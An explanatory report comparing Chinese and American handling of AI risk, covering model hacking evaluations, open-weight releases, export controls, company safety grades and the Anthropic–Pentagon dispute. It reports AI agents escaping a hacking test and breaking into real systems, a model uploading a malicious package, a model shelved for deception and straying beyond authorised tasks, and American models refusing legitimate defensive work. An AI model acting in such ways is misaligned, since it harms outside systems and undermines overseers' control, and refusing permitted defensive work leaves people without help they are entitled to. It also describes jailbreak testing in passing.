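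Chinese officials have a long record of prioritizing goals their superiors can measure. Before the government set limits on workplace deaths in 2004, officials put growth ahead of workplace safety. A provincial leader with an adoption target may likewise push hospitals and city offices to install AI agents before anyone has tested them properly. Agents are the systems that most concern TC260, because they can use tools, move data and act without asking permission.

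But the target is for how widely AI is used, not how advanced it is. A province could come close to meeting it with ordinary phones and customer service software, neither of which is likely to cause a catastrophe. The danger is greater if many institutions adopt the same faulty agent, or become so dependent on it that they cannot switch it off.

The vague definition also lets officials exaggerate AI use, as they exaggerated harvests in 1958. Actual use could then be much lower than reported, which would reduce the risk but mislead Beijing about where AI is in use. Officials' past behavior makes it plausible that provincial targets will override caution, but there is still no documented case of a local government ignoring a specific technical warning to meet its AI target.

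### Whether an adviser has opposed the leadership and won

There is no well-documented case of a Chinese adviser publicly opposing the leadership on AI and prevailing. The prominent scientists warn about the technology rather than the government's decisions. Yao, for example, can say that AI may eliminate humanity without accusing any official of a mistake. In July 2025 Yao, Xue and Fu joined other Chinese and foreign experts in signing the Shanghai Consensus, which called for international limits on AI behaviour and for developers to provide assurance that their models are safe. Its proposals went beyond what Chinese law required, but they were addressed to the whole world rather than to China in particular.

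Fu disagreed in public with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who leads an international report on AI safety. Bengio had warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu replied that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her position matched Chinese policy, so the dispute does not show what happens to an adviser who contradicts that policy.

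The legal scholars have come closer to challenging the government, since their drafts would restrict the state itself. They have not succeeded so far, but they could publish their proposals, and state media answered with arguments. This response was far milder than the treatment of Peng Dehuai, who criticised the Great Leap Forward, or Wang Yongzhi, who released camp detainees on his own initiative.

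Open release may be a harder test of whether China's leaders will follow safety advice. Xi encouraged open source in the same speech in which he mentioned loss of control, and two months later TC260 acknowledged that open models cannot be reliably repaired once people have copied them. If advisers concluded that the next Chinese model was too dangerous to publish, they would have to ask the leadership to give up a policy that brings China influence abroad.

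Any such argument would probably take place in private. Outsiders see only short summaries of Politburo sessions, so they do not know what Zheng told the leaders in April 2025 or whether anyone disagreed with him. The government did not publish Premier Li Qiang's full remarks at the 2025 conference. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns about losing control of AI, met a Politburo member and a vice minister around the same time, but the official accounts do not specify which dangers they discussed, according to Concordia AI.

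Secrecy also hides how the regulator behaves. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of AI services that have completed its filing process, but not those it has rejected or its reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has ever stopped a dangerous model, or even looked for one.

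## How Chinese and American AI companies test and release their models

The Chinese regulator makes its decisions in secret, but anyone can download the weights of many models it oversees and test them without the developer's permission. Outsiders examined two 2026 releases in detail this way, both from Z.ai, a Beijing company that Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Z.ai published scores for coding but none for the model's safeguards.

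SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks, as well as biology tasks that could help develop medicines or weapons, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

CAISI's results were more mixed. It sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But the model refused none of the ten tasks in which it was told to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. GLM-5.2 apparently responds more to stated bad intentions than to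 the danger of the task, so a criminal could avoid refusals by not stating the intention. This would also explain why the two testers got different results.

The comparison with American models is slightly uneven. CAISI tested those models as the public gets them, including any extra filters their developers had set up, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than testing the version Z.ai offers online. However, a criminal could also run GLM-5.2 privately and remove its refusals altogether.

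### How far open models lag

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long defenders have before open models, which can be downloaded, match the best closed models at hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. It then matched each open model with a closed model that had performed about as well, and compared their release dates.

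On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the network it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

AISI found that the safeguards on open models were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the best-known Chinese AI company, occasionally refused a task but complied when testers repeated the request a few times. A long attempt on the network with V4-Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the Claude models that AISI tested, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

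In July 2026 the British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a practice network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven. It gained full control of a target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. The practice network had no active defenders, so these results show a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

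### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model description, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* explains that the company had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities.

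The delay was a form of staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access to a model and widens access only after further testing. Z.ai gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions. Two weeks is enough time for partners to find and fix some serious software flaws before attackers can use the model. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A company can also use the time to make a model better at refusing harmful requests, or decide not to release it.

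But a repair protects a computer only after its owner installs it, and owners often take longer than two weeks to do so. The delay also did not make the release reversible, and the company acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used GLM-5.3. The model's download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models at hacking, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, got a similar result: GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, but by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3.

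Z.ai's delay was also short by industry standards. Moonshot had planned an 11-day gap between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, so Z.ai's delay was more unusual for its reason than for its length. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and that this requirement does not expire after two weeks.

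Z.ai recognised a serious risk and took a precaution, which is more than it had visibly done for GLM-5.2. Whether it then acted recklessly depends on what its tests found. The model's page lists scores from 16 tests of ability but none from tests of safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two weeks made GLM-5.3 safer.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI runs a monitor that compares Chinese and American models on hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, it measures what a model can do and how safely it behaves. It then combines the two into a risk index, on which capable models with weak safeguards score worst.

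In an early edition, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk index had risen within a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemistry. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had consistently low indices. The indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell, at least for hacking, so later Chinese models were not always more dangerous than earlier ones.

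Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved, but this matters less for open models, because users can remove those safeguards. The lack of progress in preventing loss of control is more worrying, because a model that deceives its operators or resists correction is dangerous even when its users mean well.

In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its monitor in July, so the figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. An index can also rise because models have become more capable, even if developers are as careful as before.

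Chinese institutions have published some unwelcome results. Concordia AI reported that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. But publishing a finding about many models is less risky than accusing one powerful company.

### China's export controls of October 2026

The Chinese government has generally encouraged open release, but in 2026 it began to consider limits. In July the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS.

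On 16 October China's Commerce and Science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The rules would ban exports of AI for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI that finds software vulnerabilities. Companies must already register certain transfers, though the rules are still in draft. Most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and open-source exports would get simpler licences, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

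The controls cover sending a restricted technology abroad to run on foreign computers, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app, or technology that is already public. GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for seven weeks, so the controls did not cover them. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Concordia AI's newsletter concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

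These rules give the government a chance to stop a model before its developer publishes the weights. The ministries cited misuse against critical infrastructure as one reason for the rules. But a government that wants to keep valuable technology from rivals would write similar rules, and nothing published so far makes registration depend on a safety test. The controls would also not protect people in China from a dangerous model that a company released only there.

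### Break-ins during American tests

American companies also had serious failures in 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help, even though the work was defensive.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings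 were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four incidents. That finding does not cover a separate incident that British government testers reported. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

Even companies that test more than most failed to contain their models. Chinese companies do not seem to have disclosed similar failures. Their models may have been less able to break out, or the companies may run fewer such tests or have kept incidents secret. The longer list of disclosed American incidents is therefore not evidence that American companies are more careless.

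### OpenAI's shelved model and dismissed researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

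This is a clear case of a company acting on a bad test result. OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so, because it could keep selling its existing models, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. There is no equally well-documented case of a Chinese company cancelling a release, though a company that did so quietly would leave no record.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking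 to METR was his job. In a letter reported by the Associated Press, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now be slower to share a worrying result with an outside evaluator. But the three could dispute the company's account in the press within days, which Li Wenliang could not safely do in Wuhan.

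### Published policies and grades

Many leading companies now publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a framework that its researchers applied to a range of models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework of their own by June 2026.

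That finding comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts, including one at a Chinese university, graded nine companies. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Google DeepMind counts as American here because its owner is American. These are the overall grades and three of the six subject grades.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
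|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

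The five American companies average 1.78 on a scale where an A is 4.0, about one letter grade above the three Chinese companies' average of 0.74. But the American companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, so which company builds a model matters more than which country the company is in. The lowest score went to a company in a democracy with stricter AI laws than the United States.

Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, and companies score higher on some of those by signing Western voluntary commitments. A Chinese company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would therefore get a poor grade. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover GLM-5.2, the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed or the dismissals at OpenAI.

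A published framework also works only if the company follows it. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety group.

### Why the companies differ

Some of the difference comes from open release, which limits what any developer can do about misuse, whatever country the developer is based in. American companies defend open release too. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others signed a letter opposing a ban on open weights, and OpenAI later joined them, according to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*. But a company that releases its models openly can still publish its safety tests.

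A shortage of computing power helps explain why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. When the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* adds that limited access to chips makes it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time. American chip restrictions may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to publish weights, a step nobody can reverse.

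The same shortage is a poor excuse for skipping safety tests. In AISI's test of a long network attack, each attempt with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, and CAISI's test of malicious hacking requests had only 30 questions. Thorough testing takes far more expert time, but a company that can train a leading model can afford basic checks like these.

Chinese companies' caution also depends on how far their models lag behind American ones. Z.ai delayed a release when its model came close to the best American ones at hacking, much as China's leaders seem to have taken the risk more seriously as the gap narrowed. American companies met these dangers first and had to respond first. But Z.ai had weaker safeguards even at a similar level of ability. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models in CAISI's safeguard tests, yet it answered more sensitive biology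 questions than the American models did.

The form of government probably matters mainly because it affects what companies must do and what their employees can say. Chinese companies largely leave extreme risks to the state, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called "complete passivity". Since the state's binding rules deal mostly with political content, a company can satisfy them without testing whether its model helps hackers. The American government has also left most testing to the companies, which is one reason their grades vary so much.

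None of the three graded Chinese companies has published a policy for employees who want to report a danger. Meta has, but the reviewers said Meta had undermined its policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. A Z.ai engineer who thought two weeks was too short would have had far fewer people to tell than the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

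## How the US government has treated advice on AI risk

The United States is the closest comparison with China because it has an elected government under the same competitive pressure. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 election platform.

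### From the repeal to the action plan

The repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI ended the government's right to know the results of companies' safety tests, though it did not make any company skip a test. US leaders themselves gave up this way of learning about problems, unlike Chinese leaders in 1958 and 2019, whose officials hid bad news from them.

Biden's government had also set up an AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that it gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". But CAISI kept testing models for hacking and biological risks, as its work on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 shows, so its work changed less than the new name suggests.

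The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's guide to managing AI risks. The plan also supported research on controlling AI models and government tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

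Kraus says the hostility to "AI safety" exists partly because some Republicans believe the phrase is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. He accepts that it sometimes covers politically divisive subjects, but warns that the administration may come to distrust all discussion of AI risk as a result. China's rules have a similar problem, since they put loss of control and illegal political content on the same list. In both countries, an engineer with a purely technical warning has to use a word that officials associate with politics.

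### The retreat from safety language in other democracies

Other democracies also began to put less emphasis on AI safety. In 2023 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed a code of conduct that advised developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. The G7's statement on AI in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that discussed AI ethics. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the European Union's AI Act.

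The trend continued at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration stressed voluntary measures led by industry. MeriTalk contrasts it with the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration, which focused on safety.

American influence explains only part of this. Kraus also blames competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI is profitable. His best example is France, which proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models but joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later. It did so in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, warned that the costs of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

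However, official language is a poor measure of what governments do. Britain's institute still tests frontier models under its new name, and the European Union kept its AI Act. China's official language instead shifted towards more concern about loss of control, but its binding rules hardly changed.

### What Anthropic refused

The administration's clearest conflict with an AI company began over a military contract. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

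In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording. Amodei refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates from a later court opinion.

Only part of Anthropic's position was safety advice. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is a technical safety warning. His objection to mass surveillance was about civil liberties and would apply even if the models worked perfectly.

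Hegseth wrote that no military contractor or supplier could do any business with Anthropic, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The government could have ended its contract with Anthropic without taking either step. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Anthropic said the government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries and had never publicly applied it to an American company.

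### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to hire other suppliers (Semafor, *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). On 27 August she struck the designation down as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, writing that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a threat (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

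The victory had little practical effect on Anthropic's military business because the second designation, made under a 2018 procurement law, remained in force. A federal appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend it in April, and on 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covered the risk that a supplier might "manipulate" a product so that it stopped performing a function. Anthropic replied that it could not switch Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions for ever. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract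 term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson concluded that "manipulate" meant deliberate deception because the same law used it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's demands.

Her warning matters for safety testing. A developer might find a dangerous fault in a model the military is using and retrain the next version to refuse the affected task. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat that repair as evidence of a supply chain risk, even if the developer had been honest. Developers might then hesitate to disclose such faults.

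On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress could settle by law what a military supplier may refuse, but it has left the dispute to the judges.

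### Gregory's argument about coercion

Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, thinks the dispute shows how a government can turn AI safety into a means of coercion. In *From oversight to coercion*, he argues that authoritarian control of technology often works without direct censorship. Officials first describe safeguards as ideology, as the administration did in its July 2025 order against "woke AI". In his account, the order did not prohibit any safeguard but made safeguards politically difficult to keep. Officials then award valuable contracts to the companies that drop their safeguards.

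Gregory compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who would both gain from cooperating each have a reason not to. If Anthropic and OpenAI both insist on limits, the limits may survive. If only one insists, the other gets the contract. Neither can rely on its rival, so both have a reason to give way. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. In Gregory's view, the government deliberately keeps the companies in this position through the way it awards contracts, and "safety" gradually comes to mean that the state can control a system rather than that the system protects the public. He therefore doubts that giving government more power over AI companies would necessarily protect anyone.

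Gregory's argument describes the companies' incentives well, but the Anthropic case fits it only loosely. Gregory fears that governments will use safety rules to coerce, whereas the Pentagon used procurement laws against a company's safeguards. China's security assessments, which test chatbots for political obedience, are a better example. OpenAI also said that its own agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the limits may not have disappeared completely. Gregory also records that Anthropic dropped binding commitments from its main safety policy during the dispute, although the Pentagon had not asked it to.

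### The government's case

The Pentagon drew its reasons largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael said this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

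A commander has reason to worry that a supplier might withdraw a tool during a war. The government also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Neither point explains why the government tried to cut off Anthropic's business with every military contractor. Gregory adds that the US military was still using Claude to choose bombing targets in Iran a week after the ban. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, although it also shows how dependent on Claude the military had become.

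The Trump administration argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Scott Kupor, who helps lead its AI task force, said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and regulate on that basis. He and other officials believe outside audits can do much of what government oversight would do, because a company whose board ignores an auditor's warning could be in serious trouble under securities law.

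But securities law mainly protects investors, and usually after the damage is done. TEPCO's shareholders sued its executives over Fukushima, and an appeals court cancelled their award 14 years after the meltdowns.

### The turn towards oversight

By mid-2026 the administration was intervening in AI more than its speeches suggested. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary process in which the Commerce Department reviews frontier models. Curi reported in October that the process had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. This is closer to China's proposed export controls than to a safety test, because it limits who can use a model without requiring the developer to make it safer.

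The rules for the reviews were confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The details of a cyberattack test may need to be secret, but keeping the rules confidential also prevents outsiders from learning what counts as a failure, as it does with China's regulator.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, though it leaves open making these steps law later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports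 that he said on the same day that he would "never stifle" AI's growth, and that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps.

Amodei signed four days after losing in the appeals court, and said when he did that AI "has very real risks". The administration had punished his company for refusing its terms, but this had not stopped him from speaking publicly about those risks.

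The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

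Government advisers had disagreed about how much oversight there should be. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed privately for some oversight, while Michael and the investor David Sacks worried that it would slow development or reduce competition. Michael is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates. Trump evidently heard both views, and under the resulting compromise the companies accept outside inspection but the government has no power to enforce it.

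### Three bills in Congress

Only Congress could make these promises binding across the country. In September 2026, technology executives publicly asked for regulation, but their warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

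By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which has become law. Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
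- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

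Any of these would give the government more power than Biden's order did, which required companies to report test results but did not let officials stop a release. But Trump opposes restrictions, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. China's government also dropped its plan for a general AI law, so for now neither country has one.

### How quickly the checks worked

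The fastest successes came from institutions that could block a measure without agreeing on a replacement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That left California free to pass a law in September requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, which federal law does not specifically do. New York's governor signed a similar law in December. By then Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

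| Check | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | Removed the proposed ban on state AI laws | Under six weeks after the House vote |
| State law | California required safety frameworks and incident reports | Eight months after the repeal of Biden's order |
| Federal court in California | Suspended, then struck down, one designation of Anthropic | About three weeks, then nearly six months |
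| Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation | Nearly seven months |
| Elections | Voters chose a new House and a third of the Senate in November 2026 | More than 21 months after the repeal |
| Congress | No law regulating frontier models by early December 2026 | More than 22 months after the repeal |

The press worked faster than any of these but could not compel anyone to act. Reporters found out which companies had undergone the confidential reviews, but not what standards the reviewers used. The disclosure of the summer's break-ins probably did more to make oversight respectable in Washington than experts' earlier arguments had. The computer scientist Robin Jia, a critic of the accord, cited the break-ins as a reason not to trust companies to police themselves.

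Elections can also remove a safeguard. Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so after he won. Voters can correct a government that ignores advice on AI risk only if they care about the issue and one of the parties offers a different policy.

### Whether the United States is an exception

The 2025 retreat is hard to blame on one administration. France turned against regulating general-purpose models while Biden was still president, and several other democracies softened their rules or language under pressure from industry and foreign competitors. Elected governments can also discount advice about AI when following it looks expensive.

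The punishment of Anthropic is more unusual, because none of the other democracies in Kraus's account had tried to cut a leading AI company off from its customers for keeping a safeguard. It happened after V-Dem had recorded a steep fall in American checks on the executive, so it may be better evidence about a weakening democracy than about democracies in general. Even so, a judge blocked the first designation within weeks, and Anthropic kept criticising government policy while it appealed the second.

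These corrections have protected critics better than they have reduced the risks those critics warn about. Judges could decide whether Hegseth had followed the law, but not whether a model was safe to release, and no federal law yet requires a developer to prove that it is. The administration took 20 months to go from repealing a mandatory reporting rule to signing a voluntary accord. AI develops much faster than that. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking after only about four months.

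## Military AI and control of nuclear weapons

Fear of a military coup, which most elected leaders don't share, gives some rulers a reason to automate their armed forces. But these rulers may also refuse to let any person or machine act without their approval. Nuclear weapons offer the best evidence on which motive is stronger, because governments have automated parts of their nuclear forces since the 1960s and former Soviet officials have described the systems their country built.

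### Why a ruler might automate, or refuse to

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains why autocracies might automate more of their militaries. A fighter squadron needs pilots, who could turn their weapons on the regime, whereas a few loyalists could run many uncrewed aircraft from one command post. A ruler may also fear that soldiers who secretly oppose him will disobey an order to launch nuclear weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) adds that a ruler need not worry about an autonomous weapon's loyalty or pay.

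The same wish for control could make a ruler unwilling to leave a launch decision to software that might malfunction or that an enemy might hack. Horowitz accepts that this may make autocrats sceptical of AI at first, but thinks distrust of their own people could outweigh it. Some autocrats also divide their forces so that no commander becomes too strong, and a single post controlling a robot army would remove that protection. China's rulers do not usually divide their forces this way, so Horowitz expects them to be more open to centralised control.

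Horowitz gives less weight to a country's form of government than to whether it believes enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. A country confident of this has little need for risky automation. He suggests that Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have more reason to be tempted by it. Russia and North Korea each have one dominant leader, and the army holds much of the power in Pakistan, so the effect of vulnerability is hard to separate from that of regime type.

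### The Perimeter system

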